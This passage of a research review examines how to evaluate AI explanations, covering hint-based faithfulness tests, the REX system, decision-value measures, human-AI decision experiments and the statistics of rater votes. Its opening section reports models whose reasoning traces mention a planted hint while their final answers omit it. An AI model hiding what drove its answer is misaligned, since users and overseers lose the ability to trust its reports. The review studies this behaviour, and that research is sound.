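The rates also depend on the details of the experiment. Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same six kinds of hint and found acknowledgement rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the standard for acknowledgement was looser and the model may have changed. Young ran the tests in February and March 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

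A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on acceptance judgements, because many products show users mainly the final answer. A keyword search is crude, and some final answers may have been too short to mention much. Still, a rater who saw only the final answers usually could not have known that a hint had decided them.

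A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted, so a trace that mentions the hint may still misdescribe other influences on the answer. Most of these hints also led to wrong answers, which an expert rater might reject anyway. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in closed-source models, also plants hints that point to the correct option. These cases are harder for people to judge, because a doctor would probably accept a correct diagnosis with sensible medical reasons even if the model had only copied the hint.

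### Explanations of answers GPT-3 had not chosen

An appendix to Wiegreffe and colleagues' study suggests that people's acceptance of an explanation is almost no evidence of how the model reached its answer. The researchers had GPT-3 answer the test questions, and it got 50.8 per cent of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46 per cent of the language-inference questions right. They then compared its explanations of the correct answers for the questions it had got right with those for the questions it had got wrong.

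On a scale from −1 to 1, the average acceptability on CommonsenseQA was 0.5 whether or not GPT-3 had chosen the correct answer. On language inference, it was −0.1 when GPT-3 had chosen the correct answer and 0.1 when it had not. Raters did see some differences on CommonsenseQA when they scored separate qualities, but their overall acceptability scores did not reflect them. The score for supporting the answer was 0.7 when GPT-3 had chosen that answer and 0.3 when it had not, and the scores for factual truth were 0.9 and 0.7.

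The prompt included the correct answer, so the study did not show GPT-3 giving false reasons for its own choices. But if someone had presented these texts to users as GPT-3's reasons for its answers, about half would have explained an answer that GPT-3 had not given, and the acceptance rate would not have shown which ones. Acceptance therefore cannot be the only test of an explanation of the model, and a filter trained on acceptance judgements has the same limitation. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise against using GPT-3's explanations in real applications until researchers understand the result better.

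### Tests that disagree

Defenders of acceptance judgements can reply that faithfulness tests are proxies too. Researchers observe only that an output changed or that a trace contains certain words, and they infer the model's reasoning from that.

Different tests can also give different results for the same explanations. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 traces. A search for set phrases found that 74.4 per cent acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces that the search had missed raised this to 82.6 per cent. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged the traces, the figure was 69.7 per cent. The method also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

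The methods disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The search and panel found that 97.3 per cent of the relevant traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 53.9 per cent for Sonnet. The search and panel alone passed 883 traces, and Sonnet alone passed 2. Young attributes this to different standards. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet's task was to determine whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the same option on other grounds could therefore pass the phrase search and fail Sonnet's test.

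Young did not have people label the traces, so we can't tell which method was most accurate. Labeling would not have broken Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because people would have judged whether a trace relies on a professor's opinion, not whether it is a good explanation.

Some tests also rest on doubtful assumptions. In one that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, researchers train a second model to make the same predictions as the first, and they judge an explanation method unfaithful if it explains the two models differently. This assumes that models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Two people can multiply the same numbers by different methods and get the same answer, and models could probably do something similar.

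Jacovi and Goldberg accept part of this criticism. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input, and asking whether they are faithful enough for their purpose. A bank might find that a method is faithful enough for ordinary applications but not for applicants with short credit histories.

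Even a better measure of faithfulness would not show that anyone had understood the explanation, because removal tests and hint tests don't involve the reader. For example, a complete list of the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

### Withholding poorly explained predictions

Stradiotti and colleagues try to meet both demands with a system called REX, which scores the explanation of each prediction. If the score is too low, REX withholds both and leaves the decision to a person. Older systems withhold predictions when the model's confidence is low or the case is unusual, but a model can be confident for bad reasons. In one of the study's datasets, on whether people are asleep or awake, the explanations tended to be worse when the model was more confident.

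REX learns from explanations labelled as high or low quality. In the main experiments, an explanation counts as high quality only if it is faithful, stable and plausible, so a convincing explanation still fails if it is unfaithful. For faithfulness and stability, Stradiotti and colleagues use the measures described above and fail the lowest-scoring tenth on each. This standard is relative, so a tenth of the explanations would fail on each measure whether all of them were excellent or all were poor.

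The researchers simulated plausibility in the five benchmark datasets instead of asking people to judge it. They listed features that an explanation should or should not use, and called an explanation plausible if it matched the list on more than half of them. For breast cancer surgery and sleep, they took the relevant features from clinical guidelines and research. For predictions of income and reoffending, they decided that characteristics such as race and sex should have a score of zero. For celebrity photographs, they decided that an explanation of the person's predicted gender should not rely on smiling, glasses or blond hair.

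The measure of success was the chance that REX would score a randomly chosen high-quality explanation above a randomly chosen low-quality one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. REX reached 0.67 on breast cancer, 0.77 on sleep, 0.90 on the photographs, 0.94 on income and 0.99 on reoffending. The best competing method on each dataset scored between 0.62 and 0.75.

The highest figures are less impressive than they look because REX mostly has to relearn a simple rule. For reoffending, plausibility depends only on whether race and sex have scores of zero, and REX receives those scores as input, along with the faithfulness and stability results that determine the rest of the label. When a language model judged plausibility instead, REX's result fell to 0.70 on reoffending and 0.71 on income, though it still beat the competing methods.

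The rule for race also penalizes a faithful explanation when the model did use a defendant's race, because that explanation will give race a score. Leaving such a case to a person is sensible, but the fault is in the model, and the explanation has correctly revealed it. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to see the explanations that REX withholds.

Stradiotti and colleagues also asked people to judge explanations. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a football shot will score, and produced explanations for 1,050 shots from Italy's top division. Each explanation showed how much five features, such as the distance to the goal, raised or lowered the estimate. Five people who watched and played football rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched their own account of the probability. The researchers removed unreliable participants and dropped explanations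 whose ratings differed widely, leaving 718. They classed explanations with an average rating below 3 as low quality.

REX scored 0.64 on these explanations, compared with 0.53 for the next best method, a score trained to imitate human ratings. REX's score was still lower than any of its main benchmark results, even though the researchers had already removed the explanations that divided people most. The labels came only from the ratings, so this experiment tested whether REX could predict human approval, not whether the combined standard of faithfulness, stability and plausibility identifies explanations that serve people better. Stradiotti and colleagues expect REX to improve users' decisions, but the participants in the football study had no decisions to make.

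## The case for judging explanations by the decisions that follow

People often want an explanation because they have a decision to make. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and a doctor whether to order a test. Some researchers think an explanation is good only if it improves that decision. By that standard, a convincing explanation fails if the loan officer approves the same bad loans as before, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

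Decisions also have outcomes that researchers can check. A borrower repays or defaults, whatever the loan officer thought of the explanation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) turn this view into a set of measurements in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They treat an explanation as information and measure its value by the expected improvement in someone's decisions when they use it. In their view, properties such as faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding.

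### Specifying the decision

The researcher starts by listing the actions a person can take and the possible states of the world, one of which is true, though the person doesn't know which. The researcher then gives each action a score, called its utility, for each state. Finally, the researcher uses past cases to determine how common each state is and how it relates to the information available about each case.

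In the main example, a doctor decides whether to biopsy a patient who may have a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 either way, because nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease. The expected score of a biopsy is therefore the probability of disease, so a biopsy is the better choice when that probability is above 0.5.

Guo and colleagues define three values, each the difference between two average scores. Two involve an ideal reasoner, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the states and always picks the action with the highest expected score.

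| Value | First score | Score to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | An ideal reasoner who has all the information about each case | An ideal reasoner who knows only how common each state is |
| Complementary to the human | An ideal reasoner who has all the information about each case | An ideal reasoner who sees only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural | People who have the explanation | People who have everything except the explanation |

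The behavioural value is the explanation's decision value. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to see the explanation or not. The other two values show how much there was to gain.

An invented example shows how the values fit together. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. With no information about individual patients, a doctor could score an average of 0.40 by biopsying everyone or 0.50 by biopsying nobody. Now suppose the patients' records divide them into a group of 40, of whom 32 are ill, and a group of 60, of whom 8 are ill. An ideal reasoner would biopsy only the first group, scoring 32 points there and 30 points for the 60 patients left alone. The average is 0.62, so the theoretical value is 0.12, the gain over the best score possible without the records.

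Doctors working without the explanation might biopsy 30 patients, of whom 21 are ill, and score 0.56. The complementary value is then 0.06. If the explanation leads them to biopsy 36 patients, of whom 26 are ill, their score rises to 0.58. The behavioural value is this gain of 0.02, a third of the 0.06 that was possible.

Guo and colleagues also calculated these values from real hospital records and chest X-rays, and found a theoretical value of about 0.12, roughly 25 per cent of the score without information about individual patients. Two of the four kinds of explanation they tried were feature scores. The other two showed the most similar past case with the same prediction or the most similar with a different one. The similar cases contained more useful information than the feature scores, but an ideal reasoner who saw any of the explanations without the records would have gained far less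 than 0.12.

The figure of 0.12 does not show what explanations could do in a hospital. The researchers chose the score of 0.5 for demonstration, and it treats a missed disease as no worse than a healthy patient correctly left alone. They inferred the disease, a heart problem, from blood tests. No doctors took part. The "human" decisions came from rules applied to radiology reports, and these simulated decisions captured very little of the useful information, since the complementary value was also about 0.12.

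The theoretical value does not depend on the explanation, so it is a useful check before an experiment. If an ideal reasoner with every patient's record could hardly do better than one who treated all patients alike, an explanation could add little. Real doctors may also know things that the records leave out. To test for this, Guo and colleagues give the ideal reasoner the doctors' decisions as well as the records. If the score rises, the doctors knew something that the records left out, and the higher score becomes the upper limit on performance.

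### Why an ideal reasoner would not need the explanation

Many explanations are computed only from the input and the prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

The software computes the loan applicant's feature scores from her application and her risk score of 0.62. An ideal reasoner who has both could work out the feature scores too, so seeing them doesn't change the probability that she will repay or the best action. In symbols, p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ), where x is the input, ŷ the prediction, z the explanation and s the state, which here is whether she repays. The result would not hold for a system that looked up a court record missing from the application, because its explanation could contain new information.

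By the same argument, the prediction is also useless to an ideal reasoner who has everything the model had. People benefit from predictions, so they are not ideal reasoners. The proof still means that anyone who offers an explanation has to assume the reader falls short of the ideal in some way that the explanation can make up for.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can help a doctor make decisions. A doctor may get only part of the information in an X-ray because getting all of it takes too much effort. An explanation that marks the important region may let her get the same information with less effort. Another doctor may understand the evidence but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help him judge whether the AI's prediction is right, since he can discount one based on features he knows are irrelevant.

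Both doctors need some knowledge of their own. A doctor who has no idea how symptoms, predictions and diseases are related cannot judge the prediction or its explanation. She would benefit only if the explanation gave direct information about the patient's condition, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

### Hotel reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people made decisions with explanations. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8.

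Highlighting random words raised people's accuracy at spotting deceptive reviews by 7 points, about 3 points less than the real highlights did. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 3 to 10 points for the random highlights and 7 to 13 for the real ones, so the real ones may have been only slightly better. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined a system whose meaningless highlights improve people's decisions, and this is a real case of something similar. The 7-point gain is useful to anyone who cares only about catching deceptive reviews, but a reader who took the random highlights for the model's reasons would be wrong. Researchers should probably include random explanations as a comparison, much as medical trials include a placebo.

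In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The reanalysis suggests that the explanations didn't help more because they contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure. They already knew the result when they made that claim, so publishing predictions before an experiment would be a better test.

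The method also works for decisions about a model. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to decide which training a model had received, using explanations that described the features most active inside it. Showing five features raised accuracy by 4 points, while showing only one or two made no measurable difference. Another language model made the decisions in place of people, so the figures may not apply to human auditors. An auditor's decision depends on what is happening inside the model, so a false account of it would usually lead to a worse decision. For this kind of use, testing an explanation's decision value therefore also partly tests its faithfulness.

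### Whether people decide better with explanations they like

If people made better decisions with the explanations they preferred, researchers could skip these experiments and ask people which explanations they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with pictures of food.

In the main experiment, participants saw 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each. The researchers analysed the results of 102 people. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the recommendations of a simulated AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time, and 65 saw the recommendations with explanations. Half of each person's explanations listed the ingredients the system had recognized, and the other half each showed four plates it had classed as similar.

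Most people preferred the ingredient lists (63 per cent), trusted them more (65 per cent) and found them more helpful (68 per cent). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But when the system was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists most of them preferred, compared with 63 per cent of the time with the similar plates.

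Explanations did help a little. People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 74 per cent with explanations as well. The system by itself was also right about 74 per cent of the time, so people would have done about as well by following every recommendation.

The researchers ran a second experiment, in which 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict what the system would decide. In this forward simulation, preferences reversed, with 62 per cent preferring the similar plates and 58 per cent trusting them more. Accuracy was 64 per cent with both kinds. A researcher who had run only this experiment would have missed the difference in catching mistakes and been wrong about which explanations people prefer when making a decision.

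Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People who have to predict the system's decision must study the explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as participants had in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations had probably made them pay more attention. People asked whether they accept an explanation also have to attend to it, so they may judge it in a way that busy decision-makers would not.

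The study is limited because it measured trust and preference, which are close to acceptance judgements but not the same, and it covered only one task with two kinds of explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Making people think first

An explanation can also become more useful without any change to its content. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of cases, and suggested replacements with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

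The researchers analysed the results of 199 people. Some got no help. Others saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the system was uncertain. The rest used one of three designs meant to make them think. In the first, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their decision. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it.

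The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) give the difference, in standard deviations, between the designs that made people think and those that showed the explanation immediately. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | No help | Explanation at once | Made to think | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42 | 56 | 57 | 0.03 |
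| Right ingredient removed, system wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 | 0.66 |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17 | 35 | 33 | 0.03 |
| Both choices right, system wrong | 18 | 3 | 9 | 0.37 |

When the system was wrong, people who saw the explanation immediately almost never found the right ingredient to remove. Making people think more tripled the success rate, but they still did much worse than people with no help. Over all the questions, it made no difference which way the explanations were presented.

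Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad suggestions, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. People rated the designs that made them think as significantly more complex than the others. They also gave those designs lower average ratings on a five-point scale for trust (3.72 versus 3.91) and preference (3.62 versus 3.78), but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

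The better evidence is that participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Liking the design may have made people careless, or those who looked closely may have noticed the mistakes and trusted the system less as a result. Either way, higher ratings predicted worse handling of the system's mistakes.

The design also helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than it helped the others. When the system was wrong, their share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The others' share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

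Most participants who got help saw the same kind of explanation, whether it appeared immediately, after a wait or after a click. Its effect on decisions differed between these cases, although a rater who read only the text would have had no reason to accept it in one and reject it in another. The decision value of an explanation therefore depends on how and when people see it, and on who they are. This is useful to a company designing a product, which needs to know how the whole arrangement works, but it makes it harder for a researcher to judge the quality of the text itself.

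### The average effect of explanations

The combined evidence from many experiments is mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and a single experiment can supply several.

People performed considerably better with an AI system than alone, but the improvement was about as large without explanations as with them. It averaged 0.62 standard deviations across 142 effect sizes from setups with explanations, and 0.65 across 228 from setups without them.

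Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.25 standard deviations with explanations and 0.21 without, though explanations should have reduced it if they let people tell good advice from bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI systems divide the work.

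That advice may go too far. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks and participants, so it does not measure the effect of adding an explanation while keeping everything else the same. An average near zero can also combine explanations that help a lot with others that do harm, as the hotel and beer reviews suggest.

In a newer analysis by the same researchers, by contrast, people gained more from a generative AI system when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, with no correction for their number, and the researchers warn that experiments with a given feature may also differ in other ways. Explanations from recent language models may be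 more useful than older highlights and feature scores, but showing this would take controlled experiments.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A weakness of decision value is that a researcher has to know which decisions were right. Guo and colleagues accept that their method applies only where someone can define a true state of the world. When an adviser explains why a company should enter a new market, a researcher may have no right answer to score the decision against.

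The researcher can sometimes use old cases whose outcomes are now known, or build cases with known answers, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained the two language models. But these cases may not resemble the ones that matter. The bank has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, but the explanations people complain about are for refusals.

A researcher may also know the outcomes but not how to score them. Doctors, for example, weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the values under a range of scoring rules and reporting the worst case. If one explanation contains more useful information than another under every rule in the range, researchers don't have to agree on which rule is right. This helps when people disagree about how bad each mistake is, but it still requires knowing the true state. Decision value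 therefore cannot replace human verdicts in the fields that concern Groth and colleagues, where nobody knows the right answer.

### Whether results carry over

Another objection is that an explanation may improve decisions on one task but not on the next. Explanations made a large difference for hotel reviews and almost none for beer reviews. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 94 per cent of the variation in how much AI systems helped people was not due to chance in sampling participants.

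Defenders can reply that an explanation's effect on decisions does differ between populations, and that a measure that hid this would be worse. Acceptance rates may not carry over from one population to another either. Researchers can also narrow down which explanations to test before they run a full experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing a few people without explanations, to see what information they fail to use, and then choosing an explanation that supplies it.

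The objection about cost is harder to answer. The food experiment in 2020 paid people $5 for 24 decisions, or about 21 cents each, and the one in 2021 paid about 10 cents per decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid about 4 cents per verdict. A single decision also reveals little about the explanation, since the person might have decided the same way without it, so researchers need many decisions, with and without explanations, to detect a difference of a few points. They can afford this when comparing two explanation methods, but rarely for each of thousands of individual explanations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on people's decisions.

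### Explanations for people with nothing to decide

Some people have a claim to an explanation even though they have no decision to make. A loan applicant who was refused and has since borrowed elsewhere may still reasonably think that the first bank owes her its reasons. If explanations mattered only for the decisions that follow, the bank could stop giving reasons to people like her.

One reply is that the refused applicant has more decisions to make than it seems. She could dispute an error in her credit record or complain about discrimination. A researcher could build a test from refusals, some based on an error and some not, and measure whether applicants who read the explanation dispute the right ones. This is a good, demanding test, because a soothing explanation that discouraged justified complaints would fail even if nearly everyone accepted it.

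But the reply does not cover every case. If a hospital's system gave a patient low priority and he died, his family may want to know why, whether or not they plan to act on the answer. The hospital owes them a true account that they can understand, even if an experiment were to show that such explanations improve nobody's decisions. Testing the account against the model can help establish that it is true. The family's acceptance is some evidence that they have understood it, although they might understand a true account and still reject it.

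## Whether yes-or-no votes rank explanations reliably

Researchers who cannot test decisions, or who have none to test, often ask people whether they accept the explanations instead. They then need to know whether the votes are reliable enough to show which system explains better. An acceptance rate has a margin of error, and it depends on how the researchers combine the votes, who votes and what question they are asked.

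### The margin of error

Suppose raters accept 160 of 200 explanations from one system (80 per cent) and 140 of 200 from another (70 per cent), and a different person casts each vote. The standard error of the 10-point gap, which is how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study, is √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 4.3 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. The first system is probably better, but its lead could be trivial or large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many votes.

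This calculation assumes that the votes are independent, which is rarely true. Paid raters usually judge many explanations each, and some are more lenient than others. If 20 people each judge ten explanations from one system and 20 others each judge ten from its rival, a few lenient people in one group could produce much of the gap. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per rater and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the interval runs from −4.1 to 24.1 points. Because that interval includes zero, the same 400 votes no longer show that the first system is better.

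Several votes on one explanation cause a similar problem. If four raters judge each of 50 explanations, the researchers have 200 votes but only 50 examples of the system's work. A common remedy is to draw explanations or raters at random with replacement, keeping all the votes for each one together, then recalculate the gap and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) uses this approach to study how language models explain refused requests. Each model explained the same refusal five times, so the study resamples refusals rather than single explanations.

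Shared items can also narrow an interval. Suppose both systems explain the same 200 answers, and raters accept both explanations for 130 answers, only the first system's for 30, only the second's for 10, and neither for 30. The rates are still 80 and 70 per cent, but the interval for the gap now runs from 4.0 to 16.0 points, because difficult answers count against both systems equally.

These margins affect results that researchers already rely on. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested their filter, which picks one of GPT-3's five explanations, on 250 questions per task. On CommonsenseQA it beat GPT-3's own probabilities by 7.9 points. If the two sets of choices were independent, the interval for that lead would run from −0.8 to 16.6 points. The true interval is probably narrower, since both methods chose among the same candidates, but calculating it requires the result for each question. When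 new raters voted, the filter's lead on language inference fell by about eight questions out of 250, which chance could easily explain.

### How the voting rule changes the winner

Most studies collect several votes per explanation, and the rule for combining them can reverse a ranking. Suppose every explanation from system A has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted by each of three raters, independently, while all three raters accept 70 per cent of system B's explanations and none accepts the other 30 per cent. System A scores higher under majority vote, with about 90 per cent of its explanations accepted against 70 per cent for B, but B scores higher if all three raters must accept, with 70 per cent against about 51 per cent for A.

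| Percentage for each system | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of yes votes | 80 | 70 |
| Explanations that at least two raters accept | 89.6 | 70 |
| Explanations that all three raters accept | 51.2 | 70 |

The chance that all three raters accept an explanation from A is 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent. The chance that exactly two accept it is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4 per cent, so the chance that a majority accepts it is 89.6 per cent. A therefore ranks higher by average or majority vote, but B ranks higher if all three raters must accept.

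The right rule depends on how people will use the explanations. If a bank sends each explanation to one applicant, the average is the chance that the applicant will accept it, so A is better. A company that publishes one explanation for everybody may want a text that nobody objects to, and B produces more of those. B is also easier to improve because one vote is enough to tell whether one of its explanations is good or bad, so a filter could learn to remove the bad ones. Filtering would not help A, because all of its explanations are equally likely to satisfy a rater.

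Requiring unanimity is a stricter test with each added rater. With five raters, A's unanimous rate falls to 32.8 per cent while B's stays at 70, so a unanimous rate from three raters can't be compared with one from five.

Real explanations fall somewhere between A and B. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' test set for CommonsenseQA, 55 per cent of the votes were yes. If every explanation had been equally likely to get a yes from each rater, all three raters would have accepted about 17 per cent of the explanations. All three actually accepted 32 per cent, so the raters were clearly responding to differences between the explanations, though not always in the same way.

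Requiring a majority vote instead of a unanimous one raised the acceptance rate of GPT-3's default explanations from 46.3 to 77.9 per cent on CommonsenseQA, and from 31.5 to 51.0 per cent on language inference. The filter still beat the simpler methods under the majority rule.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses a strict rule to score explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular task. It counts the lower of two annotators' scores to reduce the risk of giving an incomplete or incorrect explanation too much credit. This makes sense when a wrong explanation does more harm than a missing one, but it also lets one harsh annotator decide the result.

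### Measuring agreement

Two panels can produce the same acceptance rate even if one agrees about every explanation and the other about hardly any. Researchers therefore also report how well raters agree, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

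Wiegreffe and colleagues had three raters vote on each of 1,250 explanations of language-inference answers. The raters unanimously accepted 181 explanations, unanimously rejected 678, and split on the other 391. In a split vote, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree, so 20.9 per cent of all pairs disagreed. Since 29.3 per cent of all votes were yes, two votes picked at random would have differed 41.5 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 20.9/41.5, or 0.50.

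Wiegreffe and colleagues report an alpha of 0.34 for all their acceptance votes on CommonsenseQA and 0.39 for all those on language inference. The 0.39 seems too low, because their appendix gives values from 0.47 to 0.51 for the separate batches of language-inference votes, and their vote counts give about 0.50 for all of them together. The vote counts confirm the 0.34. By Krippendorff's convention, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions, so agreement was poor on both tasks.

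But alpha describes single votes, and an average of several votes is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much a longer test improves reliability, roughly estimates the gain. If one vote has a reliability of 0.34, the average of three has 3 × 0.34/(1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61, and the average of ten has 0.84. Schuff and colleagues say that noisy responses are a serious problem for labelling individual items, but that researchers with suitable statistics can still use them to evaluate a whole system. With an alpha of 0.34, a few hundred votes may rank two systems correctly even though three votes are weak evidence about any one explanation.

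Alpha can also be low when raters agree most of the time. Suppose two raters both accept 90 of 100 explanations, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree on 90 per cent, but because 95 per cent of the votes are yes, chance alone would produce about as much agreement, and alpha is about −0.05. Wiegreffe and colleagues got a similar result when raters judged the grammar of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations. The raters found almost all the explanations grammatical, and alpha was −0.01. As models improve and raters accept nearly everything, alpha will tend to fall for this reason alone, so researchers should also report the raw vote counts.

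### Careless raters and real differences

Low agreement can mean that some raters were not paying attention, or that careful raters wanted different things from an explanation. Researchers should remove careless votes, but removing careful votes because they disagree would hide that an explanation works for some readers and not for others.

Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, showed how much the choice of raters can matter. They first asked crowdworkers to rate how informative and clear each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Alpha was only 0.139, even though the workers had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98 per cent or more. They then hired seven graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and required at least nine correct answers out of ten on a test. Alpha rose to 0.721.

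The students were probably more careful, but they had also learned the researchers' idea of a good explanation, and they came from one institution. The experiment cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the rise. The students agreed nearly as much on explanations of why a post was hateful (0.68) as on explanations of logical relations between sentences (0.74), although people differ much more about what is hateful than about logical relations. Training may have taught them to agree on questions the public would disagree about.

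Wiegreffe and colleagues removed raters who worked unreasonably fast or whose removal substantially raised alpha, then had others judge the same items again. Speed is decent evidence of carelessness, but the effect on alpha is weaker evidence because a careful rater with unusual standards also lowers alpha. Removing raters for disagreeing also guarantees a higher alpha, so the reported value partly reflects the selection.

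A better test is to show some explanations twice, because a careless rater will often contradict himself and a careful dissenter usually won't. If several dissenters reject the same explanations, they probably share a reason. For example, some loan applicants may not know what a credit inquiry is. If they reject every explanation that uses the term and all the other applicants accept them, an overall acceptance rate of 50 per cent describes neither group. The bank should calculate both the acceptance rate and alpha separately for each group.

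### Votes, ratings and side-by-side choices

A yes-or-no vote records whether a rater finds an explanation good enough, but not how good the rater thinks it is. A system whose explanations are all barely acceptable scores 100 per cent, the same as one whose explanations are all excellent. This makes votes less useful for ranking as systems improve. Raters also differ in how strict they are, so some of their votes differ even when they agree about which explanations are better.

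Ratings on a scale record degrees of quality, but one person's 5 may be another person's 7. Averaging them also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 6 to 7.

In a side-by-side choice, raters only say which of two explanations is better, so they don't need a scale or a threshold for accepting an explanation. The result doesn't show whether either explanation is good. Comparing many explanations also takes more judgements, since five explanations need only five yes-or-no votes but form ten pairs.

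In Wiegreffe and colleagues' results, side-by-side choices were no more consistent than acceptance votes, although many researchers expect them to be. Across twelve side-by-side comparisons, alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, and half of the values were below 0.3. The two formats are hard to compare directly because they covered different sets of texts and alpha depends on how lopsided the answers are. For example, raters preferred the filter's choices to CoS-E's poor explanations in 93.5 per cent of cases, yet alpha was only 0.25.

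Huang and colleagues tested the formats by comparing ratings from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with the students' ratings, which served as the standard. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when all labels match. ChatGPT scored between 0.36 and 0.58 on the full scale from 1 to 7, and between 0.85 and 1.00 when the researchers reduced the scale to low and high.

This is weaker evidence for votes than it looks, because most explanations were in the high group and a rater could score well by giving the same answer every time. For explanations of hateful posts, ChatGPT's two-level labels were no better than calling everything high, while its full-scale ratings beat the equivalent strategy by 0.23 to 0.30. The experiment also didn't collect yes-or-no votes. The researchers split existing ratings at 4, so the results don't show how consistent people would be if asked to accept or reject.

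The students also compared pairs of explanations, and the researchers checked whether their choices, and ChatGPT's, matched the students' earlier ratings. Both generally did better when the two ratings were further apart. The students matched the ratings better than ChatGPT on informativeness, by about 5 points on average, but ChatGPT did better on clarity, by about 3. The clarity result is odd because the ratings were the students' own. Either their judgements of clarity were unstable or the two formats led them to judge different things.

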